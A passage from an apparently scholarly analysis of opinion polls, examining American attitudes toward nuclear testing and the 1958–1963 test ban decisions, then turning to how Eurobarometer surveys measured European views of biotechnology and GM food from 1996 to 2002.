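Many people could fear war while few mentioned testing, because pollsters usually sort answers into categories and someone who dreaded nuclear war would simply say "war". Fear of nuclear war could also increase support for testing among people who thought that tests made war less likely by keeping the United States strong. When the Minnesota Poll asked in September 1958 what the country gained from its tests, 22% said better weapons or defence and 12% said keeping up with or ahead of Russia.

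### Why worried people went on supporting tests

Graham suggests several reasons why concern about fallout had little effect on support for testing. One is that people saw fallout as a danger to future generations and the Soviet Union as a danger to themselves. The large plurality in 1958 who feared for future generations and the 61% who saw no present danger in 1961 fit this explanation. The 52% in 1957 fit it less well, because Gallup had asked about the tests then under way. But the interviewers did not ask when the harm would come, so some of these people may have been thinking of cancers or birth defects years later.

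Another explanation is faith in technology. In July 1957, Gallup told people that some authorities said new bombs would produce less and less fallout, and 49% thought this was a good argument for continuing the tests. The Eisenhower administration's scientists were making the same case for a "clean" bomb. By this reasoning, fallout was a reason to continue testing, because more tests would lead to cleaner weapons. A larger share, 60%, accepted the argument that tests were necessary to develop nuclear power for peaceful uses.

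These two results probably exaggerate how much such hopes mattered. Gallup attributed both claims to "authorities" and gave no opposing view. When Minnesotans had to name the benefits themselves in September 1958, only 5% mentioned peaceful uses of nuclear power, while 23% said the country would gain nothing from more tests. Many people evidently found the argument about peaceful uses reasonable when they heard it but hadn't thought of it themselves. It may have done more to reassure supporters of testing than to persuade anyone else.

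As an explanation, distrust of the Soviet Union has much better support in the polls. In December 1956, 88% of Gallup's respondents rated the Soviet Union unfavourably and 5% favourably. In the Minnesota polls of 1957, 80% to 87% doubted that Russia would stop testing or keep an agreement. People who worried about fallout could therefore expect an American halt to leave Soviet fallout in the air and give the Soviet Union a military lead. That is a reason to reject a unilateral halt, but not one agreed with the Soviet Union.

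Graham also cites a Gallup poll of November 1961 in which interviewers asked whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sincerely wanted total disarmament, and 79% thought he was bluffing. Graham describes this as disbelief in Khrushchev's test ban proposal, but Khrushchev had offered a ban only as part of total disarmament. A person could doubt that he wanted total disarmament and still think he would accept a ban on tests alone. The poll is good evidence of distrust, but the Minnesota questions come closer to the choice that voters faced.

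Americans distrusted Russia long before fallout became a public issue. In October 1949, 69% told NORC that they couldn't count on Russia to meet the United States halfway in solving problems. By the time most people learned what fallout was, this distrust had already given them a reason to want the tests to continue.

### The case for an active minority

Boyer gives the campaign against testing more credit than Graham does. He describes a nationwide fallout scare, with radioactive strontium in wheat and milk in 1959 and a Saturday Evening Post series called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". The best-known campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which veteran peace activists conceived in 1957. It ran newspaper advertisements, including one with the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, and drew thousands to a rally in New York in May 1960. Boyer writes that the campaign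 "unquestionably intensified public opposition to testing", although relations with the Soviet Union also made opposition rise and fall.

The polls don't show that the campaign "unquestionably" changed opinion. Boyer points out that 77% of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium in late 1959. But Gallup had told respondents that the United States and Russia had agreed to stop, and most Americans already favoured an agreed halt before SANE existed. Showing that the campaign changed opinion would require a rise in support for the United States stopping alone, or in the share of people who gave fallout as their reason. Support for stopping alone may have grown between 1955 and 1958, though by an uncertain amount. In the Minnesota and Iowa polls, the share of the public who gave fallout as their reason was about the same in 1961 as in 1958.

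A better argument for the campaign is that national averages are the wrong measure. A poll counts a person who has barely thought about testing the same as one who writes to the president every month, but politicians hear far more from the second. According to Graham, mail to the White House favoured a test ban, and newspaper columnists went from opposing one to being divided. National polls can't rule out the possibility that most supporters of testing didn't care much, and that a president could therefore stop the tests without losing many votes and please a smaller group that cared a great deal.

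The argument is weaker if people who felt strongly were also divided. In the Minnesota Poll of November 1956, 17% said hydrogen bomb tests were a major election issue for them personally. Graham calculates that only 6% to 12% of those polled considered it a major issue, opposed the tests and sided with Stevenson. That leaves 5% to 11% who thought the issue important but didn't share all of those views. Stevenson would not have learned this from his mail, since most people who wrote to him about testing supported his position.

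The active minority was also short-lived. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conferences, but it disbanded after only 25 delegates came to one in the spring of 1964. Boyer records a similar decline in other campaign groups and in the number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons, even though both superpowers kept testing underground.

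## Opinion and the decisions to halt, resume and ban tests, 1958–1963

Under Eisenhower and Kennedy, most Americans wanted an agreed halt to nuclear testing, most opposed a unilateral one, and few gave fallout as their reason. The two presidents made five decisions between 1956 and 1963 that can be compared with the polls. Eisenhower rejected Stevenson's proposal for a halt in 1956, but stopped testing in 1958. Kennedy resumed tests in 1961 and 1962, then signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

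Most histories trace the treaty to fallout. Graham finds that the dozen or so books and major articles on the subject, including work by the historian Robert Divine, agree that the fallout controversy brought a test ban to the government's attention and that public concern about fallout helped produce the treaty. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), a history of the movement against nuclear weapons, also gives popular protest much of the credit. Graham thinks that support for an agreed halt mattered more, and that campaigners who talked about fallout misread the public and helped bring about a weaker treaty than they could have had.

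### Stevenson's proposal in 1956

Stevenson proposed, in a speech to newspaper editors, that the United States stop testing its largest hydrogen bombs. According to Graham, he spent the campaign either openly calling for a unilateral halt or failing to stress that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower replied that Stevenson wanted the United States to stop alone, and that any ban would need strict inspection. Stevenson didn't deny that he wanted a unilateral halt, and he didn't address inspection.

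Between 50% and 69% of the public supported continued testing during the 1956 campaign, so Eisenhower's refusal to stop testing unilaterally matched majority opinion. But NORC's November question about Stevenson's plan included the condition that Russia and England stop too, and 65% had accepted an agreed halt in 1955, when NORC's question named no politician. Eisenhower's position was therefore popular only as long as voters believed Stevenson was proposing a unilateral halt, and he worked to convince them of this.

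Scholars disagree about whether voters heard Stevenson's message in 1956. *The American Voter*, a study that shaped later research on elections, concluded that he had made no marked impression on voters in foreign affairs. Graham objects that the study relied on open questions about what people liked and disliked in each candidate, and that its 1956 survey had no question on the test ban. Other surveys found that people knew where the two candidates stood. Graham concludes that voters heard Stevenson's message and rejected it.

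The sharp split between the parties on testing that autumn supports Graham on the first point, since voters could hardly have divided along party lines without knowing which side each candidate was on. It is weaker evidence that the issue changed votes, because someone who already liked Eisenhower could have adopted his view of testing. Most political reporters thought the issue had hurt Stevenson more than it helped him, but Eisenhower carried 41 states, and the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary dominated the last weeks of the campaign.

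Eisenhower may have known more about public opinion than his opponent did. From 1945 until Congress cancelled the contract in 1958, the State Department paid NORC for more than 90 confidential surveys of American opinion. NORC's surveys of March 1955 and February 1956, in which the same people answered questions on both kinds of halt, were probably among them. If so, the administration knew before the campaign began that most Americans wanted to continue testing and that most would also welcome an agreement to stop.

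Graham writes that Eisenhower had access to this polling and used it to shape his reply to Stevenson. Graham cites Eisenhower's 1965 memoirs, although he argues elsewhere that scholars should rely on documents from the time. Eisenhower could also have had access to the surveys without reading them, and a politician hardly needs a poll to see that "stop alone" is easier to attack than "stop together". The polls may well have influenced Eisenhower's campaign, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did.

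Eisenhower's administration did not treat his victory as a vote against every kind of test ban. Graham believes Stevenson's campaign set the cause back by undercutting officials who had been working on a ban with the Soviet Union in mid-September 1956. Any delay was short, since by May 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had instructions to seek European support for a moratorium.

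### Eisenhower's halt in 1958

In June 1957 Eisenhower was inclined to accept a Soviet proposal to halt tests for two or three years. Scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission talked him out of it by arguing that they needed more tests to develop a clean bomb, explosives for peaceful uses and better battlefield weapons for Europe. In April 1958 he asked his departments whether the United States should drop its demand that a test ban be tied to an end to the production of bomb material. The physicist Hans Bethe then reported that monitoring stations could detect underground tests from their seismic waves. Soviet and American experts met in Geneva that summer, and in August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the British government all opposed the offer.

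Graham presents this decision as defying public opinion. In April 1958, 60% of Americans had opposed stopping tests. However, Eisenhower had offered to stop only if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, and in a 1957 Gallup poll 64% had favoured an agreed halt.

Polls taken during the moratorium also suggest that it was popular. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue it, and the following March about half of Minnesotans opposed new tests. Graham lists both questions in his appendix, yet he writes that the public supported a moratorium only weakly and only for a fairly short time. One good reason for his caution is that the halt rested on promises, without a treaty or inspectors, and most Americans doubted Soviet promises. But when interviewers described a halt that both sides were observing, most people wanted it to continue. The 1958 decision passes the test of level if the polls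 match what Eisenhower offered.

The timing of changes in opinion gives little evidence of whether opinion influenced the decision to halt tests, because support for an internationally agreed halt was about the same in 1957 as in 1955. Support for a unilateral halt may have grown by 1958, but it was still a minority view.

Among college graduates, opinion changed after policy did. Graham finds that in 1955 and 1956 they were less favourable to a test ban agreement than the general public, but that they supported one more strongly than other people after Eisenhower began to speak in favour of it in 1957. The officials, editors and experts whom a president met were mostly graduates, so he could easily have mistaken support prompted by his own speeches for public pressure.

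Some evidence suggests that opinion influenced the decision, but much of it concerns opinion abroad. Graham cites two studies that credit foreign rather than American opinion with persuading the State Department to support the halt. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cited world opinion as he moved towards a ban. He had faced foreign criticism since the Bravo accident, when India's prime minister called for an end to testing, more than 100 Labour members of the British parliament signed petitions, and Dulles had to defend the tests to NATO's foreign ministers.

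Eisenhower also had reasons unrelated to public opinion. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large weapons underground, which made giving up atmospheric tests less of a military disadvantage. Lewis Strauss, the powerful chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and an opponent of a ban, stepped down in mid-1958. Graham himself warns against treating public opinion as the main cause of Eisenhower's change of mind, and these two changes better explain why Eisenhower acted in 1958 and not earlier.

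### How officials judged foreign opinion

"World opinion" could mean polls, newspapers, diplomatic notes or crowds outside an embassy. An assessment from 1962 indicates what the State Department counted. Two days after the first American atmospheric test of that year, Battle sent the White House two papers on foreign reactions for Kennedy to use in a talk with the British prime minister (*Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*). The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote one. The other, from the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, dealt mainly with the press.

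According to these papers, people across Western Europe worried about the biological effects of radiation and regretted the tests, but their reaction was "limited and mild". Groups in the centre and on the right blamed the Soviet Union for breaking the moratorium, while groups on the left tended to blame both powers. In Japan, demonstrators gathered at the American embassy and the government protested in writing, yet the department found the general reaction restrained. India's response was also milder than expected, but Ghana's government was sharply critical.

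The papers repeatedly attribute this mildness to the Soviet Union having tested first. They also credit the patient explanations that American diplomats had given other governments beforehand, though here the department was judging its own work. Neither paper relied on surveys. The department reported that official and public attitudes in Western Europe were nearly identical, but it judged public attitudes largely from newspapers and organised groups, whose views may have differed from those of most people. It expected Japanese concern about fallout to grow as the tests went on.

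In September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, Gallup asked people in the United States and abroad whether recent American actions were to blame. The share who said they were considerably to blame was 5% in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, 16% in Britain and 26% in New Delhi. Answers from one city cannot represent India, but the results fit the department's later reading, since even in New Delhi only about a quarter of people put much of the blame on the Americans.

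If foreigners blamed whichever country broke a halt, the United States could gain support abroad by agreeing to one and keeping to it. This may have been a motive for the 1958 halt that would not appear in polls of Americans. In 1954, Eisenhower had expressed hope that a moratorium would improve the country's image.

### Back to testing in 1961 and 1962

Pressure to end the moratorium began well before the Soviet Union broke it. The magazines *Fortune* and *U.S. News and World Report* attacked it in mid-1959, and Nelson Rockefeller, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, called for underground tests. Eisenhower was angry at Soviet attacks on American scientists in the technical talks, and at the end of that year he declared the moratorium over but promised to give notice before any test. Before he left office, he advised Kennedy to resume testing.

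Most Americans wanted to continue the halt in late 1959, but by the summer of 1961 most favoured new tests, according to Graham. He cites a Gallup poll from June and a Minnesota poll from July. If he is right, American opinion turned against the moratorium before the Soviet Union announced its return to testing on 30 August.

Part of that turn comes from the wording of the questions. In 1959 Gallup made the halt sound like an achievement, telling people that the two countries had made an agreement and asking whether to continue it. In June 1961 its interviewers made the halt sound like a failure. They explained that the two countries had been trying since November 1958 to reach a permanent agreement and that "no permanent agreement has been reached", then asked whether the United States should resume tests. Opinion had probably hardened as well, because the Geneva talks had gone on for more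 than two years without producing a treaty.

The Soviet tests explain the timing of Kennedy's decision to resume underground tests much better than public opinion does. Polls in June and July showed that a majority wanted the United States to resume testing, but Kennedy didn't want to and held out through the summer. He ordered the tests on 5 September, six days after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume its own.

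Approval then became overwhelming, with 89% approving of the American decision in that month's Minnesota Poll. Graham argues that opinion at this level left Kennedy with no choice but to test. However, the interviewers told people that the United States had already begun testing again before asking whether they approved of "our action", so the answers can't have caused the decision. Kennedy may well have foreseen the reaction, but the poll doesn't show that he did. Some people may also have approved because the president had acted.

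Public approval of Kennedy's 1961 decision lasted. Nearly two years later, Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that 82% approved of it and 10% opposed it. When people gave reasons in their own words, 45% of the public cited staying ahead of Russia, and another 13% said that the country had no other choice. Only 4% of the public gave danger to health as a reason for opposing the decision.

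Louis Harris, who was also Kennedy's pollster, went further and predicted that the public would demand new American tests at once if the Soviet Union tested again. That was a reasonable guess, but he had asked only about what Kennedy had done in 1961, so the 82% shouldn't be quoted as support for a future decision.

Atmospheric tests took longer to win support. Opponents outnumbered supporters in November 1961. Supporters were ahead by January and reached at least 60% in March, although a change in Gallup's wording probably explains some of the swing. The March poll may also partly reflect Kennedy's televised announcement on 2 March that atmospheric tests would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union signed a treaty first.

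Graham writes that growing public support and pressure from the weapons laboratories and the military together forced Kennedy into atmospheric testing. Pressure from the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, explains the decision better than public support does. They were pressing for atmospheric tests when more people still opposed them than supported them, and the Soviet Union had just carried out about 50 such tests. Kennedy gained little politically by giving way, since the strongly Republican and conservative voters who had been most critical of him on testing thought no better of him afterwards.

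### The treaty of 1963

Eisenhower ended up proposing a partial ban, after new studies found that underground tests were much harder to detect than Bethe had thought. Kennedy came into office wanting to return to a comprehensive ban, which would also cover underground tests. Graham finds in the records that one of the main reasons was the belief among Kennedy's advisers that the public must see the United States working for a comprehensive ban. This is some of the best evidence that opinion influenced the talks, although the advisers relied on their own idea of the public, which they had not checked against polls.

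By 1962 Kennedy had settled for less than a comprehensive ban, and that year the United States proposed a draft of a partial treaty that was close to the final text. Graham argues that Kennedy did this without knowing how many Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union, and learned it only later from the reactions of crowds at his speeches. Graham's source is Carl Kaysen, a former member of Kennedy's National Security Council staff, whom he interviewed in 1989. Several of Kennedy's advisers believed he came to regret not having negotiated a comprehensive ban.

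Graham adds that Harris and the commercial pollsters began to ask about an agreement only after negotiators had initialled the treaty in late July 1963. But the Washington Post published the Harris survey on 8 July, a week before the American envoy Averell Harriman was due to open the final talks in Moscow. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article, so the president's party at least thought the numbers worth passing on. Gallup had also asked about an agreed halt as early as 1957. Graham's larger claim still holds, because a July 1963 poll came too late to affect a choice Kennedy had made in 1962.

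The survey found 73% for a test ban agreement, 17% against and 10% unsure. Harris divided the supporters into two groups according to the reasons they gave:

| Answer and reason | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| **Favour without conditions** | **47%** |
| Find a way to end tests | 16% |
| End the risk of atomic war | 11% |
| Cut fallout | 10% |
| Stop world suicide | 6% |
| Halt the cost of testing | 4% |
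| **Favour with conditions** | **26%** |
| If Russia keeps its word | 11% |
| Only with inspection | 11% |
| If on American terms | 4% |
| **Oppose** | **17%** |
| Russia will break it | 15% |
| The country can't be weak | 2% |
| **Not sure** | **10%** |

Fallout was the reason for one person in ten, about the same share as had given it in the state polls of 1958 and 1961. Distrust of Russia accounted for nearly all the opposition and for much of the conditional support. In the same survey 82% approved of the 1961 tests, so at least

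$$73\% + 82\% - 100\% = 55\%$$

of the public both favoured an agreement and approved of having tested when the Soviet Union did. That is what one would expect of people who wanted to stop only if the rival stopped too.

In August, 63% of the people who had heard of the treaty told Gallup that the Senate should approve it, or about 49% of the whole sample. Graham writes that support in the polls published during the ratification debate ranged from 60-odd percent to 80% or more.

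Kennedy had campaigned for the treaty, and so had about 30 groups that the magazine editor Norman Cousins brought together from October 1962. Their campaign had little visible effect in the polls. Support for an agreement had already reached 64% in 1957, when Kennedy was a senator, and it stood at 73% in July 1963, before there was a treaty to promote. His speech at American University that June, which called for better relations with the Soviet Union, could have contributed to the July figure, as could the difference between the two pollsters' questions. If support did pass 80% in some polls by the autumn, the campaign probably helped, but a majority had already supported an agreement.

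The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 doesn't seem to have changed public preferences much either. Graham finds that the public had supported an agreement to stop testing, and opposed stopping alone, long before the crisis. In his account, the crisis made people more afraid of war and made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to negotiate. The leaders changed their positions in 1963 even though public opinion stayed roughly the same.

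A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In May 1963 a private survey of senators found that a comprehensive ban would fall ten votes short, which helped persuade the administration to pursue a partial one. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. Graham notes that 23 senators had consistently voted against Kennedy on related issues, and that about a dozen more could have defeated him.

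He concludes that the published polls persuaded senators that they would gain nothing by fighting the treaty. Minnesota's poll of August 1963 supports this. In it, 10% of respondents named the test ban as something that would win Kennedy votes in 1964, and only 1% named it as something that would lose him votes. For civil rights the figures were 18% and 30%, which made it a better issue for senators to use against the president.

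However, the White House had also worked hard to win over possible opponents. It promised the Joint Chiefs more underground testing and continued readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and it gained Eisenhower's endorsement. It sent senators to the signing in Moscow and kept Stevenson away. The polls probably influenced the vote, but Graham cites no statement by a senator who changed position because of a poll, and the effect remains unmeasured.

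### Graham's scale of influence

Graham's ladder, which links the size of a majority to its effect on policy, depends heavily on the test ban. Its upper levels are majority (50–59%), consensus (60–69%), preponderance (70–79%) and virtual unanimity (80% and over). He set the consensus level near two-thirds because the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty. But that rule applies to senators, and there is no obvious reason why public opinion should gain force at the same point. Other scholars he cites put consensus at 68% or 70%.

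He places the test ban decisions on different rungs. Eisenhower's moratorium is his example of a popular president defying a majority, and Eisenhower's decision to negotiate is his example of a consensus prevailing over powerful agencies. The treaty's approval illustrates preponderant support, and the resumption of tests in 1961 illustrates near-unanimity. Each placement depends on which poll one chooses:

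| Decision | A poll that supports one reading | A poll that supports another |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of 1958 | 60% against stopping (Gallup, April 1958) | 64% for stopping if all other nations agreed (Gallup, April 1957) |
| New tests, September 1961 | 89% approved (Minnesota, after the decision) | At least half in favour (Minnesota, January 1961) |
| Atmospheric tests, April 1962 | At least 60% in favour (Gallup, March 1962) | More against than in favour (Gallup, November 1961) |
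| Treaty of 1963 | 73% for an agreement (Harris, July 1963) | 49% of the whole sample for approval (Gallup, August 1963) |

The 1958 halt fits the ladder badly even on Graham's own reading. If 60% opposed the halt, Eisenhower was defying a consensus, which should prevail according to the ladder. If the question about an agreed halt is the right one, he was following a consensus. In neither case was he defying a bare majority. Eisenhower also began the moratorium and the treaty talks at almost the same time, as parts of one policy, yet Graham describes the public as opposing the moratorium and supporting the talks.

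The treaty can just as easily be placed lower on the ladder, depending on which supporters are counted. The 73% in the Harris survey includes 11% who would accept an agreement only with inspection, and the treaty Kennedy signed did not provide for inspectors. Excluding this group lowers support to 62%, and excluding all conditional supporters lowers it to 47%, a level that Graham says rarely influences decision-makers. Most of the conditional supporters probably did accept the treaty in the end, but a forecaster using the ladder in July 1963 could have justified three different predictions from this one survey.

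Both presidents were also popular. During the moratorium, Eisenhower's approval rating averaged 64% and Kennedy's 75%, so the test ban offers no evidence about how far an unpopular president could defy the public. Large majorities plausibly constrain governments more than small ones, but the ladder can predict a government's decision only if someone chooses the relevant poll question before knowing what the government did.

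Graham also uses the ladder to explain what happened after 1963. He says that many underground tests violated the treaty and argues that critics of arms control kept quiet about this because the treaty was so popular. But his evidence of violations comes from records of both American and Soviet tests, and if both countries were breaking the rules, American critics had another reason not to raise the subject.

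### Fallout or the wish for an agreement?

Graham objects to the usual account mainly because fallout alarmed people years before the government tried to negotiate an end to testing. In June 1954, three months after the Bravo accident, Eisenhower completed a review and reaffirmed his opposition to a test ban. Fallout stayed in the news over the next two years, and the administration responded in other ways. Eisenhower announced that the country would build no bigger hydrogen bombs, appointed Stassen to a cabinet-level post and agreed to scientific studies of fallout. In 1959 he took responsibility for radiation safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission. Graham accepts that public concern produced these steps, but points out that none of them was a negotiation to stop testing.

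Graham's own explanation faces the same objection, that steady opinion cannot by itself explain a change in policy. Support for an agreed halt was already at 65% in March 1955, and Eisenhower went on opposing a ban for at least two more years. NORC had asked both questions in 1955 and again in February 1956, more than a year before the policy began to shift, which weakens the possible reply that Eisenhower first had to learn about this support from the confidential polls and the 1956 election. The majority for an agreement probably made it safe for Eisenhower to stop testing, while underground tests, new advisers and foreign pressure gave him reasons to do it.

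Polls of Americans also can't rule out that fear of fallout influenced the decisions through opinion abroad. Dulles cited world opinion, and foreign protests after Bravo were largely about radiation. The fears of Japanese fishermen or British voters could have reached Eisenhower through their governments, even if few Americans opposed the tests for that reason. Wittner's history follows a movement active in many countries and is compatible with everything Graham found in American surveys, and the two disagree mainly about whose opinion influenced the decisions.

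The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout and let both countries go on developing weapons underground. These terms fit the usual account, since one might expect a treaty driven by the public's wish for an agreed halt to end all testing. But a partial ban was also the easiest kind to verify, because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors and the United States could detect tests in the atmosphere without them. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because no pollster in Graham's appendix asked Americans before the treaty whether they preferred a partial ban or a complete one.

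Graham blames the campaigners for this outcome. He argues that their focus on fallout and a moratorium hid the support for an agreement and left Kennedy in a weak position when the military demanded new tests. He is right that fallout persuaded few people to oppose testing. But the moratorium was a mutual halt that most Americans wanted to continue in late 1959, and the Soviet Union ended it for reasons that a different American campaign could not have changed. A campaign for an agreement might have won a comprehensive ban if it had persuaded ten more senators, who were worried about inspection.

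## How the Eurobarometer measured views of biotechnology, and what changed from 1996 to 2002

European polling on GMOs was more consistent than American polling on nuclear tests in the 1950s, which seldom repeated a question in the same words and so mixed changes of opinion with changes of question. The European Commission included questions about biotechnology in the Eurobarometer, its regular survey of all member states, in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2002. The published results show opposition to genetically modified (GM) food rising from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, but both percentages leave out about half of the people surveyed.

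### The survey and its questions

An international group of researchers designed the 1999 wave, Eurobarometer 52.1, with funding from the Commission. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) describes a random sample of 16,082 people aged 15 and over, weighted so that each of the fifteen member states counted as 1,000 people. The group's *Nature Biotechnology* article, *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000), dates the fieldwork to November 1999.

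The 1996 wave was Eurobarometer 46.1, and the 1991 and 1993 surveys serve as a baseline for general optimism about biotechnology. *Eurobarometer 58.0*, a page from the German data archive GESIS, dates the 2002 wave to September and October. Interviewers questioned about 16,500 people in that wave and also asked about postal services, telephones, health, pollution and crime, so few respondents were probably thinking about genes when the interview began.

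One Eurobarometer question was whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life. In 2002, 44% of respondents were optimistic, 17% were pessimistic and 25% said they didn't know, according to a Commission press release that appears in full in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech companies leaving Europe* (2003). The other 14% presumably expected no effect.

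Researchers can turn such answers into an optimism index by subtracting the pessimists from the optimists and dividing by everyone who gave an answer. For 2002 this gives

$$\frac{44-17}{44+17+14}=\frac{27}{75}=0.36.$$

The index is positive when optimists outnumber pessimists and would be 1 if everyone who answered were an optimist. Optimists made up 44% of the whole public, 59% ($44/75$) of those who gave an answer, and 72% ($44/61$) of those who expected a change for better or worse.

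According to the Commission's release, optimism declined through the 1990s, then recovered to its early-1990s level by 2002. In Germany and the Netherlands the recovery came earlier, between 1996 and 1999. In Britain, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) found in *Climate Change for Biotechnology* that optimism declined steadily through the 1990s, then rose after 1999 as opposition to GM crops and food fell.

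But a question about "biotechnology" covers insulin as well as soya beans, and people may have had either in mind. Fischhoff and Fischhoff (2001), in *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies*, warned that any statement about how the public sees biotechnology risks oversimplifying both the public and the technology. The Eurobarometer partly avoided this problem by also asking about particular uses. In 1999 there were seven, and interviewers described each in a sentence. Four of them had also been in the 1996 survey:

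| Use | Description |
|---|---|
| Genetic testing | Tests to detect inherited diseases such as cystic fibrosis |
| Medicines | Putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines or vaccines, such as insulin for diabetics |
| GM crops | Moving genes from plant species into crops to help them resist insect pests |
| GM food | Using biotechnology in food production, for example to add protein, make food keep longer or change its taste |

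The other three were bacteria that clean up oil or chemical spills, human cells cloned to replace diseased ones, and cloned animals whose milk could be used in medicines.

Each description includes a benefit, but someone who had never heard of either use would learn that one helps diabetics and the other might change how food tastes. Part of the gap between medicine and food may come from the researchers' choice of these unequal examples. However, the food question also made GM food sound somewhat better than the first products were, since Gaskell points out that they offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

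For each use, people said how far they agreed that it was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and that it should be encouraged. They could answer "definitely agree" (scored +2), "tend to agree" (+1), "tend to disagree" (−1) or "definitely disagree" (−2).

These questions measured general approval, but EU governments were deciding whether to license particular products. A person could oppose encouraging GM food and still want shops to be free to sell it with a label. Another could want governments to encourage research but approve no products until the rules were ready.

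### The half of the public that the percentages leave out

Gaskell simplified the answers by treating each as a yes or a no. Four questions with two possible answers produce $2^4=16$ combinations, and only three of these were common for every use:

| Group | Useful? | Risky? | Morally acceptable? | Encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supporters who accept risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
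| Opponents | No | Yes | No | No |

Gaskell's main percentages cover only people in these three groups, whom he calls the "decided public". This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, which is everyone except those who answered "don't know". He excludes people who failed to answer one or more of the four questions, and also people who answered all four in an unusual combination. For example, he excludes anyone who found GM food useful, safe and morally acceptable but saw no reason to encourage it, even though that is a complete and sensible opinion.

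Gaskell also prints each group's share of the whole population, which shows how many people are missing. For GM food in 1999, supporters were 10% of everyone, supporters who accepted risk were 11%, and opponents were 24%. Together they come to 45%, so the opponents' share of the decided public is

$$\frac{24}{45}\approx 53\%.$$

This figure excludes the other 55% of the public, about 8,800 of the 16,082 people in the sample. Gaskell doesn't separate those who left a question unanswered from those who gave an unusual combination of answers. Each of the thirteen unusual combinations attracted no more than 5% of the public, but together they could account for a large share of the people excluded.

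The choice of base affects the trend even more. In the table below, "support" combines both groups of supporters, and each cell shows the percentages for 1996 and 1999. The population figures are sums of rounded numbers, so they may be off by a point or so.

| Use | Support, decided public | Opposition, decided public | Support, whole public | Opposition, whole public | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
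| Genetic testing | 94 → 92 | 7 → 8 | 62 → 50 | 4 → 5 | 34 → 45 |
| Medicines | 91 → 87 | 9 → 13 | 59 → 43 | 6 → 6 | 35 → 51 |
| GM crops | 79 → 67 | 21 → 34 | 46 → 30 | 12 → 15 | 42 → 55 |
| GM food | 61 → 47 | 39 → 53 | 32 → 21 | 20 → 24 | 48 → 55 |

Opposition to GM food rose by 14 points among the decided public, but by only 4 points among the whole public, from a fifth to just under a quarter. Support among the whole public fell by 11 points, losing a third of its earlier level. Some supporters may have become opponents, but the larger net movement was into the undecided group, which Gaskell leaves out.

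The decided-public figures also obscure a fall in support for the two medical uses. In the whole public, support fell by 12 points for genetic testing and 16 for medicines, at least as much as for GM food. Among the decided public, support for these uses barely moved, while support for GM crops fell by 12 points and for GM food by 14, which makes the decline look like a reaction against farming and food alone. The medical uses differed from GM crops and food in that opposition to them hardly grew.

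Europeans may have become less sure about biotechnology in general and more hostile only to crops and food. Or interviewers in 1999 may have accepted "don't know" more readily, which would have enlarged the missing group for every use. Gaskell's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The most reliable result in the table is that supporters of GM food outnumbered opponents in 1996 and the reverse was true in 1999, whichever base is used.

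Gaskell also reports average scores for 1999, which provide another check on the missing half of the public because they don't depend on sorting people into groups. On average, Europeans were neutral about encouraging GM crops, yet two-thirds of the decided public supported them. Europeans were on average opposed to cloning animals, although 26% of the whole public fell into the two supporting groups and 19% were opponents.

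These results can both be right if opponents felt more strongly than supporters, since one "definitely disagree" cancels out two "tend to agree" answers, or if the missing half was less favourable than the decided half. For example, someone who thought cloned animals useful but immoral, and didn't want to encourage cloning, would lower the average without counting as an opponent. In either case, counting only the decided public probably makes Europeans look somewhat keener on biotechnology than they were.

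### Differences between countries

Views differed widely between countries, which the European averages don't show. The table orders the fifteen member states by support for GM food in 1999 among the decided public. The 1996 and 1999 rankings are based on support for biotechnology across all the uses in the survey, with 1 as the most supportive. The 2002 columns show whether a country's public favoured GM crops and GM food overall.

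| Country | Rank, 1996 | Rank, 1999 | Support for GM food, 1999 | GM crops, 2002 | GM food, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9 | 4 | 75% | In favour | Not in favour |
| Spain | 2 | 1 | 70% | In favour | In favour |
| Finland | 3 | 2 | 69% | In favour | In favour |
| Ireland | 10 | 10 | 56% | In favour | In favour |
| Portugal | 1 | 3 | 56% | In favour | In favour |
| Italy | 4 | 5 | 50% | Opposed | Not in favour |
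| Germany | 14 | 8 | 49% | In favour | Not in favour |
| Belgium | 6 | 7 | 47% | In favour | Not in favour |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 9 | 47% | In favour | Not in favour |
| Sweden | 13 | 12 | 41% | Not listed | Not in favour |
| Denmark | 12 | 11 | 35% | Opposed | Not in favour |
| France | 7 | 6 | 35% | Opposed | Not in favour |
| Luxembourg | 11 | 13 | 30% | Opposed | Not in favour |
| Austria | 15 | 14 | 29% | Opposed | Not in favour |
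| Greece | 5 | 15 | 14% | Opposed | Not in favour |

The figures for 1996 and 1999 come from Gaskell, and those for 2002 from the Commission's release. Gaskell's numbers for Greece contain a misprint, but the country comes last with or without it. He gives 12% supporters, 2% supporters who accept risk and 81% opponents, which add up to 95%. If the 81% is right, support was 19%, the figure the survey team gave in a later report.

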